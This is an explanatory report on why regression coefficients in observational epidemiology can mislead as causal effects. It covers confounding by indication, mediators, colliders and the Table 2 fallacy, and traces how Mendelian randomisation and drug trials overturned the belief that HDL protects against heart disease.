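*Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies* gives an invented example of 1,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers. Heart disease is four times as common among the smokers, but 900 of the smokers follow a certain diet, compared with 100 of the non-smokers, and the diet is associated with heart disease in this population.

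| | Smokers with heart disease | Non-smokers with heart disease | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the diet | 194 of 900 | 21 of 100 | 1.03 |
| Not on the diet | 6 of 100 | 29 of 900 | 1.92 |
| Everyone | 200 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 4.75 |

A logistic regression with both smoking and diet as predictors would give smoking an odds ratio of about 1.2. Most of the overall odds ratio of 4.75 came from diet. Non-collapsibility can't explain the drop, because on its own it puts the overall odds ratio closer to 1 than the subgroup odds ratios, and here the overall odds ratio is much further from 1.

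Adjustment works only for confounders that researchers have measured and put in the model. Nobody knows how much confounding remains in real data, so statisticians study it in simulations, where they set the true effect. Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, simulated people with multiple sclerosis who caught COVID-19. They made smoking multiply the population's odds of severe illness by 1.225 and made age and sex influence who smoked. Across 1,000 samples of 3,470 patients each, the unadjusted odds ratio for smoking averaged about 1.77. Estimates that adjusted for age and sex averaged within 0.01 of the true value.

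### Treatment given because of the predictor

Doctors do not hand out treatments at random, and their reasons for choosing a treatment are often also reasons to expect a good or bad outcome. This is confounding by indication:

treatment ← state of health → outcome

In the same simulation, Reinhammar and Waernbaum looked at multiple sclerosis drugs. One group of drugs multiplied the odds of severe COVID-19 by 1.42. Which drug a patient got depended on disability, the type of multiple sclerosis and other illnesses. The unadjusted odds ratio for the harmful drugs averaged about 0.94, so they looked slightly protective. That can only have happened because the patients who took them were at lower risk to begin with.

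The predictor can also be a warning sign that leads doctors to treat:

warning sign → treatment → lower risk

Suppose 30% of patients with some sign would die without treatment, compared with 10% of patients without the sign. Doctors treat everyone who has the sign, and treatment cuts their risk to 8%. The odds ratio for the sign is then 0.78, so a dangerous sign looks protective. Asthma appeared protective in a model of pneumonia deaths for the same reason. The odds ratio is accurate for prediction as long as doctors keep treating these patients. If a hospital stopped treating them because of it, 30% of them would die.

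Adding treatment to the regression would not help here, because every patient with the sign gets treated and nobody else does, which leaves no untreated patients with the sign to compare. This violates positivity, the condition that every kind of patient must have some chance of getting each treatment. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, point out that nobody can detect confounding by indication from coefficients and p-values.

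### Adjusting for a step on the causal path

Chemotherapy lowers the number of white blood cells, which fight bacteria:

chemotherapy → low white-cell count → bloodstream infection

The white-cell count is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome. If researchers add it to the model, the odds ratio for chemotherapy compares patients with and without chemotherapy who have the same count. It then leaves out any effect chemotherapy has by lowering the count, so it will probably shrink. At best, it measures the direct effect, the part that does not pass through the mediator. A doctor who wants to know how dangerous chemotherapy is for a carrier needs the total effect, which includes every path.

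To estimate a total effect, researchers should adjust for confounders but not for mediators, and they can't tell the two apart from the data. In the smoking example, diet was a confounder because it influenced smoking. Suppose instead that smoking dulls the sense of taste and so changes what people eat. The 2,000 records and the regression would be the same, and the odds ratio for smoking would still be 4.75 without adjustment for diet and about 1.2 with it. But 4.75 would now measure the total effect, and 1.2 only the part that does not pass through diet. Smoking could therefore be very harmful or almost harmless in this population, depending on whether smoking influences diet or diet influences smoking.

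### Selecting on a common consequence

Babies whose mothers smoked in pregnancy are lighter on average and more likely to die in infancy. But among low-birth-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked tend to have a lower death rate. Epidemiologists call this the birth-weight paradox. The lower rate does not necessarily mean that smoking protects small babies.

The likely explanation is that smoking is only one of several causes of low birth weight, and some of the others are much more dangerous:

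smoking → low birth weight ← birth defect → death

In an invented population, 1 baby in 101 has a serious birth defect, whether or not the mother smokes. All babies with a defect are small, and half of them die. Among babies without a defect, 1% die if the mother does not smoke and 2% if she does, whatever their weight. Smoking raises the share of these babies who are small from 4% to 10%.

| | Mother does not smoke | Mother smokes |
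|---|---|---|
| Small, with a defect | 50 of 100 die | 50 of 100 die |
| Small, without a defect | 4 of 400 die | 20 of 1,000 die |
| Normal weight | 96 of 9,600 die | 180 of 9,000 die |
| All small babies | 54 of 500 die (10.8%) | 70 of 1,100 die (6.4%) |
| All babies | 150 of 10,100 die (1.5%) | 250 of 10,100 die (2.5%) |

Smoking doubles the death rate of every baby without a defect and never helps any baby, but the odds ratio for smoking among small babies is 0.56. A fifth of the small babies whose mothers do not smoke are small because of a defect. When the mother smokes, smoking is often the only reason the baby is small, so a defect is less likely.

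Low birth weight is a collider here, meaning a characteristic with two arrows pointing into it. Smoking and birth defects are unrelated in the whole population, but they become associated when researchers look only at small babies or hold birth weight fixed in a regression. Adjusting for defects would solve the problem in this example, but with real records researchers would have to know about, and have data on, every serious cause of low birth weight. Birth weight may also be a mediator, if being small is itself dangerous, so adjusting for it can both remove part of the effect of smoking and add a false association.

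The same thing happens when researchers study only people who reached a hospital, had a particular test or agreed to take part. They have then selected on a common consequence before fitting any model, and readers can't see this from the list of predictors.

### Predictors tied together by arithmetic

Some predictors overlap because one is calculated from others. The COVID-19 model from Alessandria, for example, includes both diabetes and the Charlson index, which is calculated partly from diabetes. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and the cholesterol in other particles. Some laboratories calculate LDL from total cholesterol, HDL and triglycerides instead of measuring it.

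Suppose a third predictor is exactly the sum of the other two, x₃ = x₁ + x₂. The weighted sum in the model contains the terms

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃

When x₃ = x₁ + x₂, adding any number c to β₁ and β₂ and subtracting it from β₃ leaves β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ unchanged. Every patient keeps the same predicted risk, so the likelihood is the same for every choice of c. Depending on c, x₁ and x₃ can each look harmful or protective.

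Real predictors usually overlap only partly. The likelihood then has a single maximum but falls very slowly away from it in some directions, so the standard errors are large and small changes in the data can change the coefficients a lot. Statisticians call this collinearity.

### The Table 2 fallacy

In a typical medical paper, Table 1 describes the patients and Table 2 lists the adjusted odds ratios from one regression, one row per predictor. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named the mistake of reading all the rows in the same way.

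Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke over the next ten years. Age and smoking might influence both, so the researchers adjust for them:

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁(HIV) + β₂(smoking) + β₃(age)

In the causal diagram, age influences smoking, HIV and stroke, smoking influences HIV and stroke, and HIV influences stroke. If the diagram is correct, β₁ gives the total effect of HIV, because the model holds the two confounders, age and smoking, fixed. But HIV is a mediator for smoking, so β₂ leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. Smoking and HIV are both mediators for age, so the age coefficient leaves out the effects of age that pass through either one. The three odds ratios appear in one column, but only the one for HIV measures a total effect.

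Suppose that something unmeasured, such as poverty, influences both smoking and stroke. Poverty is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model holds fixed, so the HIV row is still right. The smoking row is confounded by poverty. The age row is also wrong, because age and poverty both influence smoking, which makes smoking a collider, and holding it fixed creates an association between age and poverty.

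| Row | If the diagram is correct | If poverty also affects smoking and stroke |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect | Total effect |
| Smoking | Effect apart from the path through HIV | Confounded |
| Age | Effect apart from the paths through smoking and HIV | Biased by a collider |

*On the Uses and Abuses of Regression Models* (Carlin and Moreno‐Betancur, 2025) cites Westreich and Greenland for the claim that no reasonable assumptions make every coefficient in a regression a causal effect. That is a little stronger than what Westreich and Greenland showed, since all three coefficients in their first diagram measure effects of some kind. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to using regression for prognosis and for intervention, allows that a model can give the total effects of its other predictors under "extremely restrictive circumstances". One such case, rarely found in disease, would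 be a set of predictors that don't influence each other and share no unmeasured causes with the outcome.

The only direct count of the fallacy here comes from dentistry. Akinkugbe, Simon and Brody (2021), in *A scoping review of Table 2 fallacy in the oral health literature*, read 421 observational studies published in four oral-health journals between 2013 and 2018 and found it in 189 of them (45%). Dental researchers may be better or worse at this than others, but misuse of regression also seems common in medical journals. Carlin and Moreno‐Betancur reviewed papers from June 2022 in *Pediatrics*, *Neurology* and *BMJ Open*. Of the 57 papers, 36 used regression, and 25 of these misused it, though that count includes other mistakes, such as adjusting for predictors without a good reason. In ten papers, the researchers had asked only which risk factors for a condition were important, without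 saying whether they wanted to predict it or prevent it.

Journal rules may make this worse. According to Reinhammar and Waernbaum, *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomised trials, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* doesn't allow it in observational studies. Researchers can follow the rule by writing "risk factor" or "associated with" and still draw a causal conclusion. For example, in the study that inspired the simulation, the investigators found no significant association between multiple sclerosis drugs and severe COVID-19, and concluded that this supported the advice to keep taking the drugs. That advice is sound only if the drugs do not cause severe illness.

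Some uses of these tables are reasonable. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo argue that when a disease is new, as COVID-19 was in early 2020, a table of adjusted associations can quickly show which patients are in danger and suggest what to study next. They ask researchers to describe the odds ratios as associations within a particular model and to avoid words like "protective". Neither they nor Westreich and Greenland propose banning the tables.

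### A table from Wuhan

*Serum albumin combined with high-density lipoprotein cholesterol as a novel marker* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether blood levels of albumin, a protein, and HDL cholesterol are a better marker of coronary heart disease together than separately. The study included 2,568 patients at a hospital in Wuhan who had coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The 1,824 patients with at least one major artery narrowed by half or more counted as having coronary heart disease, and the other 744 were the controls. The product of the two measurements had an AUC of 0.808, compared with 0.770 for HDL and 0.752 for albumin.

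Some of the other rows of the regression table are very strange.

| Predictor | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| LDL cholesterol, per mmol/L | 0.86 (0.79–0.94) | 0.28 (0.18–0.44) |
| Total cholesterol, per mmol/L | 0.85 (0.79–0.92) | 4.10 (2.65–6.33) |
| Albumin divided by HDL | 2.53 (1.89–3.38) | 82.7 (3.7–1,859) |

If the adjusted odds ratio for LDL measured an effect, raising a patient's LDL by 1 mmol/L would cut the odds of heart disease by 72%. But trials and genetic studies have established that LDL causes heart disease. He and colleagues do not discuss the LDL result, so the explanation that follows is this report's inference from their tables.

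LDL already looked slightly protective before any adjustment, and lipid-lowering drugs could account for that. Of the patients with heart disease, 94% took such drugs, compared with 79% of the controls. The likely diagram is:

heart disease → lipid-lowering drug → lower LDL

Here the outcome influences the predictor. Doctors prescribe LDL-lowering drugs to people who have heart disease or seem likely to get it, and these drugs often lower LDL by a third or more. The median LDL was 2.37 mmol/L in the patients with heart disease and 2.51 in the controls, so a blood test on the morning after admission may mostly have shown who was getting better treatment. The researchers did not include the drugs in this regression, and including them would not have been enough, because the important figure is each patient's LDL before treatment.

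This explanation is uncertain because the paper does not state when the patients started the drugs. If many started only after the blood test, the drugs could not have lowered their measured LDL. Selection could then partly explain the odds ratio. Everyone in the study had been sent for angiography, which doctors order because of high cholesterol, chest pain or an abnormal heart tracing. A patient with low LDL was probably sent for one of the other two reasons, and may therefore have been more likely to have narrowed arteries.

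Neither explanation accounts for the fall from 0.86 to 0.28 after adjustment, or for total cholesterol moving from 0.85 to 4.10. These changes seem to come from the arithmetic of the regression, which included LDL, total cholesterol and triglycerides. The researchers left out albumin and HDL to avoid collinearity, but apparently kept their product and their ratio. Multiplying the product by the ratio gives albumin squared, and dividing the product by the ratio gives HDL squared, so the model still contained both measurements indirectly.

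The odds ratio for LDL therefore compares two patients with the same total cholesterol, triglycerides, albumin and HDL, one of whom has 1 mmol/L more LDL, so the other must have 1 mmol/L more cholesterol in the remaining particles. In a typical patient with heart disease, those particles carry only about 0.85 mmol/L (the median total minus the median LDL and HDL). Triglycerides largely determine how much cholesterol they carry, so hardly any two patients differ in this way.

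When a patient's LDL rises by 1 mmol/L, total cholesterol rises by the same amount, so both odds ratios apply and their product is 0.281 × 4.096 = 1.15. Each odds ratio is far from 1, but together they give only a small increase in the odds. The combined odds ratio doesn't measure an effect either, because the drugs and the selection of patients still distort it. Its confidence interval can't be calculated from the table.

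The odds ratio of 82.7 has two causes. One is that it is for a difference of a whole unit in the ratio, which is far larger than the usual difference between patients. The median ratio was 0.49 in the controls and 0.55 in the patients with heart disease. Per 0.1, the odds ratio is 1.56, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.12. But the unit does not explain why the interval became so much wider after adjustment. On the log scale, the standard error of the ratio's coefficient was almost 11 times as large in the adjusted model as when the ratio was the only predictor, and this comparison does not depend on the unit. The obvious reason is that the ratio overlaps with the other predictors.

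The table also has the unadjusted odds ratios for hypertension, diabetes, smoking and drinking in the wrong rows, as the patient counts show. For example, the table gives 1.81 for hypertension, but the counts give 2.43, which the table lists for smoking. The discussion also lists smoking as an independent risk factor, although its adjusted odds ratio of 1.29 had an interval from 0.80 to 2.09.

The product of albumin and HDL may still help detect heart disease, which was the purpose of the study. But the LDL coefficient, like the body-mass result in the dementia risk score, is implausible, and the investigators published it without questioning it.

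### One exposure at a time

Many epidemiologists accept all these objections and still use regression to estimate effects. To address them, they first choose one exposure, the predictor whose effect they want to know, and one outcome. *Reflection on modern methods* uses the example of how much starting chemotherapy raises the risk of a blood clot in a vein. Then, before fitting a model, researchers draw a causal diagram that includes everything they believe to be relevant, whether or not they have data on it.

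The diagram determines which predictors belong in the model. The adjustment set should be enough to remove confounding and should leave out mediators and colliders. Reinhammar and Waernbaum describe a simpler rule for researchers who know only part of the diagram, which is to adjust for anything that causes the exposure, the outcome or both. Each exposure needs its own model. In the HIV example, Westreich and Greenland would estimate the effect of HIV from a model with HIV, smoking and age, the total effect of smoking from a model with smoking and age, and the total effect of age from a model with age alone. They suggest printing only the results for the exposure and naming the other predictors in a footnote. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, calls the other coefficients "not worth reporting" when the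 aim is to estimate an effect.

Instead of relying on a coefficient, researchers can use the fitted model to predict every patient's risk twice, once as if everyone had the exposure and once as if nobody did, and compare the two averages. The result applies to the whole population and avoids non-collapsibility. In the simulation, Reinhammar and Waernbaum recovered the true effects almost exactly when they used this method with logistic regression. With a random forest, they estimated the odds ratio for smoking at about 1.38, above the true value of 1.225. When they combined the forest with a second one that predicted who would smoke, the average error was close to zero.

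A model used to adjust for confounding does not have to be interpretable, but the causal diagram behind it does have to be readable. A simple model may still work better in a small sample. Westreich and Greenland worried that the wish for a neat table leads researchers to choose simple models over flexible ones that would remove confounding better.

The remaining step is to ask how wrong the diagram could be. One common test is the E-value, which gives the strength that an unmeasured confounder would need to explain away an association completely. For a risk ratio (RR) above 1:

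E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Treating the Giannella score's odds ratio of 3.07 for chemotherapy as roughly a risk ratio gives an E-value of 5.6, so an unmeasured factor would have to be associated with both chemotherapy and bloodstream infection by risk ratios of about 5.6 each to produce the whole association. Risk ratios of about 3.0 each would be enough to bring the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.78, down to 1. Whether such a factor exists is a medical question, and leukaemia is a reasonable candidate, since many patients with leukaemia have chemotherapy and the disease itself weakens their defences against infection.

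Researchers can test parts of a diagram against data. For example, if smoking influenced heart disease only through diet, the association between smoking and heart disease should disappear among people with the same diet. In the invented population, it nearly disappears among those on the diet. But it would also disappear if diet influenced both smoking and heart disease and smoking had no effect. *What question are we trying to answer?*, a paper on causal studies in veterinary medicine, points out that an algorithm cannot distinguish confounders, colliders and intervening variables. This also rules out the usual automatic ways of choosing predictors, such as keeping those with small p-values.

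The method has also been hard to follow in practice. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* reviewed 234 health articles that used causal diagrams, so the researchers were presumably among the more careful. Only 21% of the articles stated which effect the researchers wanted to estimate, and 49% clearly reported the adjustment set that their diagram implied. In 73%, the researchers reported estimates from a different set of predictors or one whose origin was unclear. Among 130 papers on causal questions in *Gaps in the usage and reporting of multiple imputation for incomplete data*, 82% named a set of variables to control for confounding, but only 31% showed a diagram.

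To estimate the effect of LDL from the Wuhan records, a researcher would need to know when each patient started lipid-lowering drugs, what their LDL level was before that, and why the doctor ordered the angiography. She would also need data on family history, income and lifestyle, which He and colleagues list among the factors they could not adjust for. Using a different regression on the existing columns cannot make up for this missing information.

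## From risk factor to disease mechanism

LDL cholesterol is now one of the best-established causes of heart disease. Epidemiologists first identified it with regressions that linked high LDL to heart attacks. The same kind of regression linked high HDL cholesterol to fewer heart attacks, and the two findings looked equally good. Genetic studies and drug trials later confirmed that LDL contributes to heart attacks, but mostly contradicted the idea that HDL prevents them.

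### Where risk factors came from

The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 in a town outside Boston, where doctors examined about 5,200 residents and followed them to see who developed heart disease. In 1961 William Kannel and his colleagues described the first six years. High cholesterol, high blood pressure and a thickened left side of the heart all predicted heart disease, and people with more of these were at greater risk. In *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk assessment*, Wong, Budoff and colleagues (2022) credit Kannel with coining the term "risk factors" in 1961.

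Counting cases in groups of similar people works for one or two risk factors but not for many. Seven risk factors with three levels each make 2,187 combinations, so a study of 5,200 people would average two or three people in each. In 1962 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield avoided this problem by using Ronald Fisher's method for finding the weighted sum that best separates two groups, here people with and without heart disease. He applied it to cholesterol and blood pressure together, and in 1967 he, Kannel and Jeanne Truett published a fuller analysis of the Framingham data. Fisher's method assumes that the predictors follow bell curves. Logistic regression gives risks of the same form without that assumption, and Davey Smith (2019) writes in *Post–Modern Epidemiology* that it "rapidly became ubiquitous" in the field.

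Kannel valued the equations as a cheap way to find people who needed preventive treatment, and they are still used for that. Other researchers used them to search for causes, and critics objected almost at once. Davey Smith quotes the geneticist Edmond Murphy, who complained in 1978 that some of these formulas offered "no insights whatsoever" into the origins of disease, however well they predicted it.

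### Two coefficients that looked alike

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles. LDL particles can lodge in artery walls and build up the deposits that cause heart attacks, while HDL particles can carry cholesterol from the walls back to the liver. A doctor reading a table of odds ratios would therefore have found both results plausible.

*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) gives odds ratios for heart attack from cohort studies with more than 25,000 participants. They are per standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ, so LDL and HDL cholesterol can be compared on the same scale. The odds ratio was 1.54 for LDL and 0.62 for HDL, both with narrow confidence intervals. People with one standard deviation less HDL had 1.61 times the odds of a heart attack, so HDL was if anything the stronger predictor.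 By the early 1990s many epidemiologists agreed that HDL was protective, and the public came to know it as "good cholesterol".

### Using genes in place of a trial

Mendelian randomisation tests whether a characteristic causes a disease by comparing people who inherited different versions of a gene that affects that characteristic. A child gets one of each parent's two copies of a gene, and chance decides which. People who carry a variant that raises HDL should therefore resemble non-carriers in diet, income and most other possible confounders, much as the two arms of a randomised trial do. Ancestry is an exception, and researchers usually adjust for it. Heart disease and its treatment also can't change the genes a person was born with, whereas treatment may well have distorted the LDL result from Wuhan.

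The idea goes back to the question of whether low cholesterol causes cancer. People with low cholesterol seemed to get more cancer, but an undiagnosed cancer might have lowered their cholesterol. According to *Using genetic variation for establishing causality of cardiovascular risk factors*, Katan originally proposed looking at versions of the apolipoprotein E gene, which influences cholesterol levels. If low cholesterol caused cancer, people born with a cholesterol-lowering version should get cancer more often.

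The method depends on three conditions:

- The variant must affect the characteristic.
- The variant must not be associated with confounders.
- The variant must affect the disease only through the characteristic.

Voight and colleagues looked for a variant that met all three for HDL. Their main test went as follows.

1. They chose a variant of LIPG, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6% of people carry it, and carriers had 0.14 mmol/L more HDL cholesterol, or 0.29 standard deviations.
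2. They checked that carriers did not differ detectably from other people in LDL, triglycerides (another blood fat), blood pressure, body mass or diabetes.
3. They worked out what to expect if the observational odds ratio measured an effect. An odds ratio of 0.62 per standard deviation becomes 0.62^0.29 = 0.87 for carriers, or 13% lower odds of a heart attack.
4. They compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not. The odds ratio for carriers was 0.99, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.11.

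The expected value of 0.87 lies just outside that interval. To estimate the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in HDL, researchers divide the variant's coefficient for the disease by its coefficient for HDL. The result here is log(0.99) / 0.29 = −0.035, which is an odds ratio of about 0.97, or practically no effect.

They then repeated the test with a score made up of 14 common variants that affect HDL but not LDL or triglycerides. As a check on the method, they did the same for LDL with 13 variants.

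| Source of the odds ratio | LDL cholesterol | HDL cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort studies | 1.54 (1.45–1.63) | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) |
| Genetic scores | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |

All four figures are for heart attack, per standard deviation. The researchers used logistic regression to link the individual variants to heart attacks, so the advantage of the genetic figures comes from the predictor, which chance assigned at conception, and not from a better model.

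The genetic odds ratio for LDL is larger than the observational one, probably because carriers of these variants have had higher LDL all their lives. *Lifelong Reduction of LDL-Cholesterol Related to a Common Variant* found closer agreement between genetic and observational estimates. People with two copies of a variant in the gene for the LDL receptor had LDL levels 0.38 mmol/L lower than people with none. A standard risk formula predicted 21% less heart disease from that difference, and the researchers observed 23% less. When they adjusted for LDL, the variant's association with heart disease disappeared (odds ratio 0.99), as expected if the variant works only through LDL. The adjustment was useful for this test, but it would be a mistake if they wanted the variant's total effect, because LDL is a mediator.

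Voight and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual variants. Nine of the ten they tested that raise LDL were associated with more heart attacks. Of the 15 that raise HDL, only six were associated with fewer heart attacks, and all six also changed LDL or triglycerides. One variant that raises HDL was associated with 31% more heart attacks.

### How firm is the HDL result?

Later research cast doubt on the main test. *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* combined much larger datasets, including about 370,000 people from the UK Biobank, and linked the same LIPG variant to higher triglycerides. If triglycerides are harmful, this increase could have cancelled out a benefit from HDL, and the third condition would fail. The evidence from the genetic score is also limited, because the score contained few variants and its confidence interval does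 not rule out a modest benefit.

Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014), in *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions*, tried to get round both problems. They used 185 variants, allowed each one to affect LDL, HDL and triglycerides at once, and estimated the three effects together. Their results suggested that HDL might protect the heart after all. *A robust and efficient method for Mendelian randomization*, which used 86 variants, notes that the answer depends on the statistical method. The usual method had pointed to a protective effect, while methods designed to cope with some unsuitable variants suggested no effect.

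Rare mutations provide more direct evidence, though from fewer people. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports that Danish carriers of mutations in ABCA1, a gene that affects HDL, had HDL levels 17 mg/dL lower than noncarriers. In one of the Danish cohorts, a difference of that size was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.70 for heart disease. But the carriers' odds ratio for heart disease was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.62.

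According to *HDL Is Not Dead Yet*, people with a mutation in another gene, SCARB1, have more HDL and also more heart disease. The "good cholesterol" theory predicts that they would have less heart disease. SCARB1 makes the receptor through which the liver takes up cholesterol from HDL particles. A high HDL reading can therefore mean that the particles are collecting a lot of cholesterol, or that the liver is taking up too little of it. A regression on HDL readings cannot distinguish these two causes, because the blood test does not distinguish them.

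Some researchers now measure how well a patient's HDL draws cholesterol out of cells in a dish, and patients whose HDL does this well have less heart disease. Voight and colleagues point out that this new measure could mislead in the same way as the old one, and they recommend testing it genetically too.

### Drugs that raise HDL

Torcetrapib blocks a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein* describes a trial in which 850 people with inherited high cholesterol took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. After two years, average HDL was 52.4 mg/dL on atorvastatin alone and 81.5 mg/dL on the combination, which also lowered LDL further. In the cohort studies, an extra 15 mg/dL of HDL was associated with an odds ratio of 0.70 for heart attack. If the higher HDL caused the lower odds, a difference of 29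 mg/dL should have halved them.

The larger trial counted heart attacks and deaths in about 15,000 patients. Pfizer, the maker of torcetrapib, stopped it in December 2006 because more patients were dying on torcetrapib than on atorvastatin alone. This did not prove that raising HDL is useless, because torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, an effect unrelated to HDL.

But other ways of raising HDL also failed. Adding niacin to a statin raised HDL and lowered triglycerides without preventing cardiovascular events, and hormone replacement therapy raised HDL without preventing heart attacks. *CANHEART* calls the record of HDL drugs a "string of failures". The one partial exception is a later drug of torcetrapib's type, which gave modest protection in one trial, although *A robust and efficient method for Mendelian randomization* suggests that its effect on LDL may explain this. Drugs that lower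 LDL have done much better in trials. Wong and colleagues report that, in trials of one newer class, researchers found no LDL level below which further lowering stopped helping.

The genetic dispute over HDL may not be over, but no one has found a way to raise HDL that reliably prevents heart attacks. HDL still predicts them, and the standard American risk calculator rightly includes it. Doctors can also change a patient's values in the calculator to estimate the "effect" of improving a risk factor, which is reasonable for smoking. But entering a higher HDL value lowers the calculated risk, even though a drug that raised HDL by the same amount would probably not help the patient.

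### When epidemiology was the black box

HDL was one of several disappointments. In 1993 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two studies in which people who took vitamin E had much less heart disease, and within about a decade more than a third of American adults were taking supplements that contained it. Randomised trials then found no cardiovascular benefit. Davey Smith points out that a difference in exposure couldn't explain the conflicting results, since both kinds of study looked at people taking vitamin E supplements. Beta-carotene was also associated with less cancer, and a biochemical theory about antioxidants offered an explanation, but trials found no protection.

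By then epidemiologists were arguing about whether their field had a deeper problem. They called research "black box" if it linked an exposure to a disease without explaining the steps in between. In this sense a logistic regression is a black box even if a doctor can read every coefficient, because the coefficients don't show what happens inside the patient.

Petr Skrabanek, a Dublin doctor and persistent critic of preventive medicine, attacked this kind of research in the articles "The Poverty of Epidemiology" and "The Emptiness of the Black Box". He thought a list of associations did not explain a disease without a mechanism linking the risk factors to it.

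Savitz (1994), in *In Defense of Black Box Epidemiology*, replied with a thought experiment about a very good study, with accurate data and careful control of confounding, in which an exposure is clearly associated with a disease. In one version, animal experiments had already suggested the same link. In another, nobody had done any. In a third, laboratories had repeatedly failed to find a mechanism. Savitz asked whether the study itself should be interpreted differently in each case. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021), in *Turtles all the way down*, agree with him that it should not, because a study's quality depends on how well its groups can be compared, and laboratory results from elsewhere can't improve that.

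They add that the strength of a single study differs from the strength of the evidence as a whole, as a rough calculation shows. A study good enough to multiply the odds of a causal link by five raises its probability from 50% to 83% if laboratory work had already made the link as likely as not. If repeated laboratory failures had left the probability at 5%, the same study raises it only to 21%. A doctor should act differently in these two cases.

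Mervyn Susser, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, thought that both sides were studying disease at too few levels. EpiMonitor's *Susser Discusses "Ecologism" as New Paradigm* reports a 1995 lecture in which he divided the history of epidemiology into three eras. In the first, reformers cleaned up cities because they believed bad air caused disease. In the second, scientists looked for germs. The third, after the Second World War, was the era of the black box, which Susser credited with the findings on smoking and lung cancer. He wanted epidemiologists to move on to study every level that influences disease, from molecules through individuals and families to the whole globe. For smoking, that might mean DNA damage in a lung cell, a person's addiction to nicotine, and a country's tobacco taxes. Susser and Susser (1996), in *Choosing a future for epidemiology*, called this idea "Chinese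 boxes", after boxes that fit inside one another.

In 2004 Sander Greenland, who later helped to name the Table 2 fallacy, defended risk-factor research with two colleagues. They argued that well-replicated associations are useful even without a theory, because they give later theorists facts to explain and predictions to test. In their example, kidney cancer, researchers had separately studied risk factors such as high blood pressure, diet and smoking. Those results could then be used to assess a theory that the cancer involves lipid peroxidation, a kind of chemical damage to fats in cells.

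Mayo and Spanos, in *When Can Risk-Factor Epidemiology Provide Reliable Tests?*, agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument too easy, because nearly any theory can be made to fit associations that researchers already know. An association tests a theory only if it would probably have come out differently had the theory been wrong. They thought the kidney cancer research succeeded because its investigators deliberately checked for errors and rival explanations, and that a large number of descriptive reports alone would not have been enough.

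### Does a cause need a known mechanism?

The philosopher Alex Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, examines the view that researchers may conclude that A causes B if and only if they have identified the mechanism. He doubts that any epidemiologist holds this view in so blunt a form, but he finds traces of it in their writing.

He first argues that identifying the mechanism is not necessary. Scientists may not have found a mechanism that exists, and they can have excellent evidence for a cause without knowing how it works. Turks have known for centuries that water turns the spirit raki cloudy, though most could not have explained why. Requiring a mechanism also leads to an endless regress, because each step in a mechanism is itself a causal claim that would need its own mechanism.

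Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that establishing a cause requires both statistical evidence and evidence of a mechanism. Their example is Ignaz Semmelweis, whose evidence that disinfecting hands prevented deaths after childbirth did not convince doctors until germ theory could explain it. Broadbent agrees that doctors reacted this way but argues that they should not have, because ignoring the evidence about disinfecting hands would have been unreasonable even if nobody had ever discovered germs.

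He does accept that showing how A actually causes B proves that A causes B. But researchers often show only how A could cause B, which proves much less. Even a real mechanism may not be the useful one. Stomach acid does contribute to ulcers, and doctors had studied how in detail. But this held them back from finding the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes many ulcers, because they believed that no bacterium could survive in so much acid.

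Cholera supports his first argument well. In the 1850s John Snow went from door to door in London and showed that the disease followed the water supply. Most doctors believed that bad air spread disease, and many rejected his claim because he had no convincing mechanism. They had one, and it was wrong. The philosopher's critics could reply that Snow did have a mechanism in mind, since he thought that cholera passed from person to person. Broadbent answers that Snow's theory may have led him to the evidence, but it is not the reason why his evidence convinces people today. Buis and van Roosmalen add that the authorities acted on his findings at once by disabling the Broad Street pump. (Deaths there were already falling by then, so the pump is a weaker proof than the door-to-door survey.)

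Smoking is a more mixed case. The German doctor Fritz Lickint called it a cause of lung cancer in 1935, largely on the basis of population data. In 1959 Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers, another factor, such as a hormone, could fully explain the difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers. No one could suggest a plausible candidate. The E-value later built on this argument. Governments had started to warn people about smoking long before scientists worked out, in the 1990s, how a chemical in tar damages a particular cancer-related gene. But laboratories had produced tumours by painting tar on mice in the 1950s, so the epidemiologists did not have to rely on associations alone.

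Researchers had a strong association between high HDL and less heart disease, and a plausible explanation of how HDL could protect arteries. Many concluded that it did. But they lacked evidence that raising HDL in a living person improves that process, and the SCARB1 mutation suggests that it sometimes does not.

### How the doubted associations turned out

In 1995 the journalist Gary Taubes argued in the *Science* article "Epidemiology Faces Its Limits" that observational studies might be inherently unable to detect weak causes. He listed many findings he thought dubious and cited a standard by which risk ratios below 3 hardly deserved serious consideration.

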